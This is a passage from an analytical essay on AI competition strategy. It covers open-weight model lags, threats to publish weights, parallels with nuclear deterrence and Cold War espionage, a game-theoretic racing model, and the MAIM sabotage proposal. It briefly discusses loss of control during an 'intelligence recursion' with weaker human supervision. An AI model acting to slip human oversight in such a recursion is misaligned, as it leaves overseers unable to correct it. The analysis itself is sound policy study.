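| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capabilities | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
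| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | Best available | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag in general abilities range from 3.4 to about 6 months, partly because it matched GPT-5.4 on one set of tests but only the older GPT-5.2 on another. People also measure the lag differently. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release, but five if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, by which time the frontier had passed K2.6's score. Epoch uses the second method and also treats an open model as having caught up when the difference is within the margin of error. Without that allowance, its average lag rises from four months to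 six.

Open-weight developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected something similar of Kimi K3, which scored exceptionally well but seemed brittle. If so, a lag estimated from public tests is too short.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI's estimate of their lag in cyber fell between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch's estimate of their general lag rose slightly, from three months to four. AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Soon afterwards, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which reached an average of step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap within weeks.

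### Models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons use models that evaluators could access. As Epoch AI acknowledges, leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate probably understates the gap. If a laboratory finishes a model three months before releasing it, an open model that is four months behind by release dates is seven months behind what the laboratory has.

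Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could repair software before attackers had anything similar. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a delay makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

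The release argument concerns the rival's best model, whether or not it is public. The published lags describe companies that were already behind, so they don't show how close a frontier laboratory could bring recipients to its rival. If A published its unreleased model, recipients would trail B only by as much as A does, but if it published a model it had been selling for six months, they would start well behind both companies.

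### How quickly a release loses its effect

Suppose A publishes a model equal to the best in existence and then publishes nothing more. At first the lag is zero, but the frontier keeps moving. METR tracks this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. After t months, the frontier is therefore ahead of the published model by a factor of

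2^(t / 3.6)

The length of the tasks that the best models can handle grows by a factor of 2.2 in four months, 3.8 in seven and about 10 in a year. The best public models in METR's tests can handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model four to seven months behind would manage tasks of roughly 7 to 12 hours.

Applying this formula to AISI's lag of four to seven months combines two different measures, since the lag comes from cyber tests and the doubling time from METR's software tasks. A model with twice the time horizon also isn't necessarily twice as useful. Using cyber data for both measures gives a somewhat smaller gap. In February 2026 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons, at 80% reliability, were doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the same lag corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in time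 horizon, though newer models have since beaten AISI's projections.

Even a gap of this size would undo the equalisation in the earlier example, where A's release raised the rest of the world from 50 to 100, level with A and B. If A and B then double their capability while the rest stay at 100, the totals are 200, 200 and 100, and the shares are the same as before the release. If capability in these units grew as fast as time horizons do, the doubling would take 3.6 months.

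This also weakens the threat. In the version with a threshold, B jumped to 120, and A's release held B's share to 0.375, below the 0.42 it needed to win everything. But once A and B had each doubled, B would have 240 out of 540, or 0.44, and would win with a delay of only a few months. To prevent this, A would have to keep publishing its new models.

The rest of the world also improves, which slows the decay. Open-weight developers have stayed within several months of the frontier for years, and a release by a leader would give them a better starting point. But the rest of the world had those developers before A published anything, so A's release adds only the difference between its model and the best open one. That difference disappears once open-weight developers reach the same level by themselves, perhaps within half a year.

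### If AI speeds up its own development

A fixed lag in months becomes a larger capability gap when progress is faster. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range for this speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time for time horizons fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a lag of four to seven months would mean a 4.7- to 15-fold gap in time horizon.

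Published weights could help recipients join in this acceleration. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code for AI chips, that matched or beat widely used compilers on the tests it supported. K3 also designed a chip for a tiny AI model in a single 48-hour run. Clark cautions that Moonshot didn't mention using any of this to train K3, but thinks future models might do such work. Recipients of a strong enough model could use it to do the work of an AI research staff.

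The usefulness of that staff depends on computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. Research also needs experiments, which require chips, so adding more AI researchers does little if chips are the bottleneck. Davidson thinks the doubling in speed rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view, since more research labour has already produced that speedup. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, so a laboratory couldn't discover them without more computing power.

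Recipients with few chips are at a disadvantage whether the bottleneck is experiments or research labour, because they need chips both to run experiments and to run copies of the published model that do the research. Suppose a leading laboratory and a recipient start from identical weights, but the laboratory's capability doubles every 3.6 months and the recipient's doubles every 7.2 months because it has fewer chips. After a year, the laboratory's capability has grown about tenfold and the recipient's about threefold, which puts the recipient six months behind. After two years, it is twelve months behind.

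Publishing weights would do more to narrow the gap between competitors if small research teams could make large advances with few experiments. Davidson sees only a little evidence so far that they can. If he is right to take the computing bottleneck seriously, a company that fears a rival's self-improving AI would do more to keep up by securing chips than by publishing its weights. The rival could run those weights in its own data centres the same day.

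## How far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

A release threat broadly resembles nuclear deterrence, in that a developer warns it will do something damaging and irreversible if a rival crosses some line. But MAD depended on more specific conditions, and a release threat meets only some of them.

### Harm

The analogy fails seriously on the scale of the damage, because MAD relied on a loss so large that even a small chance of it could outweigh the gain. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the first integrated American nuclear war plan would have killed perhaps 600 million people in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. That figure excludes deaths from Soviet retaliation. Publishing a model, by contrast, leaves the rival's staff, data centres and software intact. In the earlier example,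 B started with 40% of total capability and still had 37.5% after the release.

Early atomic arsenals fell short of this standard too. According to a Russian weapons laboratory study that Holloway describes, the roughly 1,000 bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won it a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 the United States had hydrogen bombs and could have turned the Soviet Union into a "radioactive desert". Improvements in models do not make releases more damaging in the same way. A stronger model raises the value of the lead, which is the prize, but a release can still take away little more than that lead.

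### Survivability

Model weights are easier to hide than missiles. Kimi K3's compressed weights fit on one large hard drive, so a developer could keep copies in several countries and no rival could be sure of destroying them all. The analogy holds in that narrow sense, since the copies would be about as safe as missile submarines.

The comparison weakens over time. A warhead that could destroy a city in 1960 could still destroy one in 1970, but a frontier model that goes a year without updates can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as those the newest models can handle. A rival therefore doesn't need to attack the model file, because the rival's own progress makes it useless. In the example, once B reaches 150, A can't stop B from dominating, even though A still has all its copies.

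Another difference is that a government owns its nuclear force but doesn't own a company's model weights. If it wants to keep those weights secret, it can take over the company or threaten its managers with prison, without having to find every copy. Hiding copies therefore doesn't protect a company's ability to release its weights against its own government's wishes in the way that keeping submarines at sea protects a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

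### Credibility and the doomsday machine

Nuclear retaliation would not bring back anyone who died in the first attack, so a government has little reason to carry it out once deterrence has failed. Holloway finds it especially troubling that American officials therefore had to convince themselves they would retaliate in order to make an adversary believe it.

Schelling's answer was that people can strengthen a threat by giving up their ability to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, has to stand and fight. Around 1960, the strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case, a "doomsday machine" that would automatically kill everyone on Earth if an enemy took a specified action. The threat would not depend on anyone's willingness to carry it out, but Kahn rejected the idea because a single malfunction would end humanity. The nearest real counterpart is the Soviet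 Perimeter system, which Russia reportedly still maintains. According to the Modern War Institute, Perimeter was designed to pass authority over nuclear weapons down the ranks if an attack cut off the leadership. Some American analysts want the United States to build an AI-enabled version, partly to make U.S. threats more believable.

A developer could build something similar by handing out encrypted copies of its weights in advance and arranging for the key to become public automatically when a stated event occurs. The key is a short string of characters, so it would be even easier to hide than the weights. But a computer can detect a rival's product launch far more easily than a secret training run, and a false alarm would permanently give away the developer's best model. The developer would also have to tell its rivals about the arrangement in order to deter them, and its own government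 would then hear of it too.

Schelling's other idea, the threat that leaves something to chance, did describe Cold War practice. Holloway says Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev believed in brinkmanship and said he had learned it from US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officials on each side wondered whether hardliners had taken control on the other. After removing Khrushchev, his colleagues accused him of bringing the world to the edge of nuclear war three times, over Suez, Berlin and Cuba.

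The equivalent for AI would be the risk that someone leaks or steals a leading model, which probably grows as the model becomes more valuable. But a threat that leaves release to chance is a weak deterrent. In the example, B would hold back only if it thought a release was at least 93% likely, so a 10% risk of a leak, which companies already accept, would not be enough.

A threat to release a model's weights is in one respect more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Retaliating after a nuclear attack gains the victim nothing, but a developer about to lose everything to a dominant rival would be better off publishing its weights. Its threat would therefore be believable without a doomsday machine to carry it out automatically. The analogy weakens here because a release threat raises fewer doubts than a nuclear one in these circumstances, but it works only if rivals have almost no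 doubt that the developer would follow through.

### Observability

Under MAD, each side had to recognise an attack. Early-warning systems sometimes gave false alarms, but nobody could have overlooked a real attack for long. A release threat requires A to recognise a capability before B uses it.

Governments had trouble judging a rival's capabilities even in the nuclear case. In October 1946, American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a history published by the CIA. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and Western aircraft picked up the radioactive debris. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw other evidence, the Modern War Institute notes. When the United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952, Holloway says, Soviet leaders weren't sure that it was a hydrogen bomb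 and had no estimate of its power.

These mistakes did not undermine retaliation, because it could wait until missiles were in the air. A release has to come earlier, and AI training, unlike a nuclear test, leaves no debris in the atmosphere to detect. The Modern War Institute expects people to recognise superintelligence gradually and late, if at all. Proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage face the same difficulty. The analogy fails on observability for a release threat unless the rival announces what it has built.

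### Repetition

A developer can publish each model only once, and after that it can no longer use the threat of releasing that model. The United States, by contrast, had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons by 1960 and could in principle have used a few and threatened to use the rest, although the officers who briefed President Kennedy on the war plan insisted that he couldn't order just part of it.

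A could publish an older model first to show that it was serious, but this would use up part of the threat. If that model had a capability of 80, the rest of the world would rise from 50 to 80, and publishing A's best model later would add only 20 units instead of 50. A can restore the threat by training a new model, so this weakens the analogy but doesn't defeat it. But A has to keep spending heavily on new models to maintain the threat, while a nuclear arsenal can remain dangerous for decades without being used.

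### More than two players

MAD described two main players, which no longer fits even nuclear strategy well. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the United States, China and Russia all seeking to upgrade their arsenals. The AI competition involves at least three leading American companies, several strong Chinese developers and two governments with a close interest in the result.

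With more than two competitors, it is harder to direct a release of model weights at just one of them. If A releases its weights because C has pulled ahead, B loses its lead too, even if B held back as A had asked. The more likely this is, the less B gains from holding back.

Additional rivals weaken the analogy with nuclear deterrence, but they can also help deterrence by increasing the number of developers who might publish. If three rivals each had a 70% chance of responding to B with a release, and decided independently, B would face a 97% chance of at least one release, which is above the 96% needed to deter a jump to 120 in the earlier example. In practice, however, each of the three would prefer that another company give up its best model by publishing it.

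### Bystanders

Openly releasing a model's weights gives bystanders the weapon, whereas a nuclear war would have poisoned and starved people in neutral countries without giving their governments nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare AI chips with uranium as materials that governments could control. They find no direct nuclear parallel for the spread of trained weights, which could undermine such controls.

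The superpowers eventually worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when the two were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit further spread. The analogy fails for bystanders because a threat to release a model's weights uses proliferation as the punishment. Some recipients might use the model for attacks, and the victims could include the publisher's own customers and fellow citizens. This makes the threat harder to believe and gives the publisher's government a reason to prevent the release.

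### Proposals to share the secret of the bomb

Publishing weights more closely resembles attempts to end the American nuclear monopoly by sharing what the United States knew. The monopoly lasted from the first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949, and people argued against it before it began.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the British and American bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, who spoke with him at length that August. Bohr warned that without an agreement on control, the lasting danger to everyone might outweigh the short-lived lead of the countries that had the bomb first. He thought the countries in the lead should raise the matter with their allies while the war was still on. In 1945 he added that if they waited until the work was further along, the approach would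 look like coercion. Bohr published these memoranda in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

Bohr's proposal came with conditions that a release of model weights lacks. Countries would have to share their scientific discoveries and open every large technical project, industrial or military, to international control, in return for a guarantee of common security. In 1948 he urged the US Secretary of State to offer the Soviet Union immediate openness on a mutual basis. He thought even a refusal would help, because a government that refused would be admitting doubts about its own cause. By 1950 he was calling publicly for an "open world" in which every country could see the others' military preparations.

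Openness of this kind would have addressed the problem of observability. The AI counterpart would be letting inspectors into laboratories. Other people learn little from a model's published weights about what its developer, or anyone else, is training next.

Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew openness would go against the Soviet government's character. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his history of the Soviet bomb but had changed his mind by the end. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. He still thinks Truman might have reduced the distrust that followed by telling Stalin plainly about the bomb at the Potsdam conference in 1945, as an official committee had recommended.

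Other proposals would have handed the technology to an international authority. Soon after the war, Time reported that Albert Einstein wanted to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government and opposed giving it to the Soviet Union. The US government's Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a body that would control nuclear raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. So did the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946.

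The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, according to Hatz, conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and warn that rivals will see AI proposals the same way if the proposals preserve one country's lead. An open-weight release at least avoids this objection, because the publisher gives up its lead first. But it also puts the technology beyond anyone's control, whereas the plans of 1946 would have put somebody in charge of it.

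### Theodore Hall and the Soviet bomb

Theodore Hall did something much closer to publishing. In late 1944, as a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, he wrote a description of implosion, the method used to detonate the plutonium bomb. A friend carried it to a Soviet intelligence officer in New York. Hall supplied more details twice in 1945, according to a book about him cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*.

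In a written statement to those authors, Hall did not admit to any particular act of spying, but he explained that in 1944 he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if an economic depression followed the war. In an interview the year before he died, he said that a monopoly might have turned one country into a menace like Nazi Germany.

Hall resembles the insider who leaks a company's weights. He acted alone, and his government didn't know. His leak could therefore narrow the American lead but couldn't deter American leaders, who had no reason to change their behaviour while they believed their monopoly was safe.

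Historians disagree about how much espionage mattered, and few give a number. A 1994 publication from the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, cites estimates that the spies saved Soviet scientists about two years. Holloway thinks the Soviet physicists would have succeeded without the intelligence, though more slowly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, told them about an unexpected problem with plutonium and gave them a detailed description of the bomb. The first Soviet bomb copied the American design. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, believes that espionage spared the Soviet physicists false leads and helped "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge", The Moscow Times (2019) reported.

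An American forecast weakly supports the two-year figure. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that another country could build a bomb in five years, or around 1951. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that such forecasts did not explicitly allow for spying. Subtracting two years for spying gives 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, though the match may be a coincidence.

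Even with the American design, the Soviet Union didn't have a bomb until 1949, two years after the date first promised by Igor Kurchatov, who led the project. Gordin writes that shortages of uranium and the poor state of Soviet heavy industry did the most to slow the work. The United States and its partners had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. In 1945 Soviet searchers found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Holloway reports that this alone saved a year on their first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

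Secrets alone are not enough for a recipient that lacks the physical means to use them, whether uranium for a bomb or chips for AI. The comparison isn't exact, because someone still has to build a bomb from its design, whereas a model's weights work as soon as a suitable computer loads them. Publication could therefore equalise capabilities much faster than it did in the 1940s.

Soviet leaders were also slow to act on what they knew. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Soviet leaders felt no urgency even as the first American test approached, according to a description of Holloway's book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. People who download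 a published model have less reason to doubt what it can do, because they can run it and see.

According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a different lesson from the spies. He argues that key ideas from an advanced AI project would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind the leader, which would have little time to work on safety. If Ord is right, a lead in AI would shrink anyway, and a deliberate release would only speed this up.

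### Whether the end of the monopoly brought stability

The journalist David Lindorff argues that Hall and Fuchs helped create mutual deterrence and may have saved the world, according to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024). Holloway says that Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, similarly defends that work in his memoirs on the grounds that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

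The events right after 1949 don't fit this well, because the exposure of a leak sped up the race. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and four days later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Six weeks after that, he approved an all-out programme, and the Fuchs revelations "definitely influenced" that decision, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Beria saw the news of Truman's first order and immediately asked for plans for a Soviet hydrogen bomb, which Stalin approved before the end of February.

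Mutual vulnerability developed long after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Through the 1950s, by Holloway's estimate, the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States. It decided to match the American arsenal only after the Cuban missile crisis, and built up its forces through the 1960s and early 1970s. The crisis, the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War, therefore took place after the monopoly ended but before the two sides were equal. An open-weight release that narrows a lead without eliminating it could leave AI competitors in a similar position.

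It is also unclear what danger the spies prevented. The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and the Federation of American Scientists says the West was not inclined to try. The United States might have become more aggressive if the monopoly had lasted longer. There is only one historical case to judge from, a limitation that, according to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe raise in their study of the period.

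Much of the restraint that did develop came from fear of the weapons. Khrushchev often said he couldn't sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons in 1953. In 1959 he told his generals that the party leadership would not go to war, because even a victory could be catastrophic. In the letters that ended the Cuban crisis, he and Kennedy each appealed to the other's understanding of what a war would mean. An equal distribution of AI models would not produce this fear unless people also came to see the models as similarly destructive.

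### A shared catastrophe and a single winner

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI wouldn't restrain competitors, even if the catastrophe would harm all of them, including the one that built the AI. Tan models two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

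AGI is worth V. With probability π it does what its developer intends, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each competitor D. Deployment costs I, and the follower gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A competitor prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is larger. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out, which leaves

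V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. As an illustration, suppose the winner gets everything (S = 0), AGI is as likely to fail as to work (π = 0.5), I is 1 and D is 100. Each competitor will race to deploy once AGI is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if AGI is worth more than 102. Between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both competitors race towards an outcome that they expect to leave them worse off. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region without deterring either competitor. If D rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 2 to 1,002.

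An article from the Lowy Institute makes the same argument. No company would normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might do so if it believed it would otherwise lose its sovereignty to a rival.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that doesn't attack survives. Waiting then has a payoff of about zero, so D doesn't cancel out, and a larger D makes a first strike less attractive. But this difference comes from what each model assumes about the rival. In the nuclear model, a side that waits is safe because its rival waits too, whereas the follower in the AGI model suffers the catastrophe because its rival deploys anyway.

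The assumption can be relaxed. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if this competitor waits, and let both get zero if nobody deploys. With S = 0, deploying is better than waiting when

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (q) | Value above which deploying is better than waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 0% | 102 |

The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to the decision to deploy only if the rival is certain to deploy. Even a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12. Likewise, if a government were sure that a nuclear attack was coming and that striking first wouldn't make the destruction any worse, the size of the destruction would give it no reason to hold back.

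Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 paper Tan discusses, model an earlier stage, when both sides can still choose whether to race. They find that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. Which model fits better depends largely on whether competitors can see each other holding back. Tan's bleaker result is more likely when they can't see this clearly.

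The payoffs are also based on the assumption that both competitors are equally careful. If a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D gives it more reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and suggests it drives several leading AI companies. The effect would reverse for a developer that thought its rival was more careful, though few seem to think so. If such a developer gave its own AGI a 50% chance of working and its rival's a 60% chance, it would deploy only above a value of 22, not 2.

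The assumption that the follower gets nothing is also doubtful when the competitors are nuclear-armed states. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if nuclear deterrence survives, it will limit what an AI winner can impose on a nuclear-armed loser. Goldstein and Salib ask whether it will survive in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). For instance, AI might find missile submarines by detecting faint disturbances in the water, but the Modern War Institute expects it to also help the side that is hiding, by creating convincing decoys. Nuclear deterrence does little to protect a developer that loses to a competitor in the same country, because companies have no nuclear weapons.

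Publishing weights would change how competitors divide the value of AGI. Suppose that a release is certain and timely, and that each competitor's share of the value matches its share of capability. In the earlier example, the leader would have 37.5% after a release, and the follower and the rest of the world would have 31.25% each. Leading would then be worth only a little more than following. With the same numbers for π, I and D, the value of AGI at which competitors start to race would rise from 2 to 32, so a release would remove much of the reason to hurry. But the leader would have a positive expected payoff only if AGI was worth more than 272, because it would keep a smaller share of the gains and still suffer the whole catastrophe. At values between 32 and 272, the competitors would still race even though the leader's expected payoff would be negative.

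This calculation leaves out the chance that one of the recipients causes the catastrophe. It also ignores how closer competition affects safety. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues combined features of nuclear arms races and patent races in one model and found that closely matched competitors pose particular dangers.

Tan's remedies include sharing the prize and making a developer legally liable for unsafe deployment. The shared loss, D, cancels out because the follower bears it too, but a penalty that only the leader pays would not. Tan calculates that this penalty would have to reach twice D. No court could collect such a sum after a global catastrophe, so the developer would have to fear the penalty beforehand. A rival state could also threaten a loss that falls only on the leader, without relying on a court, by threatening to wreck the leader's data centres before it could deploy.

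## Deterrence by sabotage: mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a deterrence regime based on this threat and named it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). This is the best-known version of the comparison between AI and mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

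### Why a state would sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. If it loses control, the system might harm every country. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so the state has a reason to stop the project even if it can't tell which is more likely.

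Assurances from the rival would probably not help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls this fear "trampling", meaning that the United States would use a decisive AI advantage to undermine another country's survival.

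The project they worry about most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate, since China has been only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. That is plausible, because when progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. Humans would also supervise a recursion less closely than ordinary research, which makes loss of control more likely.

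A worried state might begin with espionage and go on to covert sabotage of the rival's training runs, then to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny advocating such attacks. They say that states would have the motive and the means to carry them out, and that MAIM therefore already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

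TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version of the argument for general readers, is more cautious and only predicts that MAIM will become the default, which is easier to defend. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argued that no real race was under way yet, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers moved freely between countries, and developers were still publishing the weights of many frontier models. The US government's June 2026 order cutting off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models suggests that this is changing. But a month later, the United States still had no national strategy for deterring theft or sabotage of its own AI systems, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes as a significant gap. States may be able to sabotage each other's projects without having a deterrence regime.

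To make the regime more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to state which projects they would not tolerate and how they would escalate. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and distinguishing dangerous projects from data centres that serve consumers. They advise states against fortifying their projects against sabotage, because a rival might take this as preparation for a bid for dominance. Eventually, inspections could replace some of the spying.

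### How MAIM differs from MAD

Under MAIM, a state acts against a rival that has done nothing more than build an AI system, whereas MAD threatens retaliation for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The regime is mutual because every state's AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage.

| | MAD | MAIM | Release threat |
|---|---|---|---|
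| Trigger | Nuclear attack | Bid for AI dominance | Bid for AI dominance |
| Response | Destroy the attacker's country | Disable the project | Publish a competing model |
| Deadline | None, if forces survive | Before the project succeeds | Before the rival exploits its lead |
| What the rival keeps | Very little | Its staff, knowledge and other projects | Everything except its exclusive lead |
| Can the threatener repeat it? | In principle | Yes, while targets remain exposed | Only with a new model |

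Some objections to MAIM fail because they treat it as retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, including the ability to identify an attacker and the ability to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither ability. A developer may hold back because it expects sabotage, even if it would never learn who was responsible.

Other critics think the difference makes MAIM more dangerous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for the American research organisation RAND, argues that nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first. MAIM reverses this by making a first strike the normal response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the nuclear parallel is only a teaching aid, and that MAD worked even though its assumptions were never fully met. If the parallel is only a teaching aid,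 the long nuclear peace is weak evidence that MAIM would work.

### How reliable sabotage must be

Wildeford and Delaney object that cyberattacks might delay a project without ending it, and that its owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that even if sabotage usually worked, a state might as well go ahead with its project, since giving it up would also mean losing it.

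A small calculation makes the problem clearer. Suppose that superintelligence is worth G to the state that builds it, that the project costs I, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. A state that doesn't try gets zero. Trying is worthwhile when

(1 − s)G > I

If G is 100 and I is 1, sabotage deters the state only if the state thinks the sabotage is more than 99% likely to succeed. This is deterrence by denial, and its weakness is that it requires near certainty. A threat to publish a model has the same weakness, and had to be at least 93% certain in the earlier examples.

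Sabotage could also lead to a wider conflict. Let W be the further harm that the state expects to suffer if its project is sabotaged. Trying is then worthwhile only when

(1 − s)G > I + sW

| Further harm from conflict (W) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 10% |

MAIM can therefore work even if sabotage is unreliable, as long as the builder expects something much worse than a wrecked data centre to follow. But the saboteur would suffer in a wider conflict too. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case they would never carry out the sabotage.

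Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Protecting a project against sabotage costs money that would otherwise pay for research, and a state that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. In the example, if protection raised the cost of the project from 1 to 30, a 70% chance of sabotage would deter the state even without further conflict. But the protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed, so the saboteur doesn't clearly gain.

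A stronger point in MAIM's favour is that a saboteur can try again, unlike a developer that has already published its model. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, five attempts would have a 97% chance of stopping the project. In practice, the target would improve its defences after the first attempt.

Critics at RAND also doubt that physical attacks are realistic. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. But a saboteur may not need to hit hundreds if only a few data centres can train a frontier model. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attack showed that data centres are vulnerable, but attacking them in small Gulf states is much less risky than attacking them in a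 nuclear-armed state.

### Seeing the danger in time

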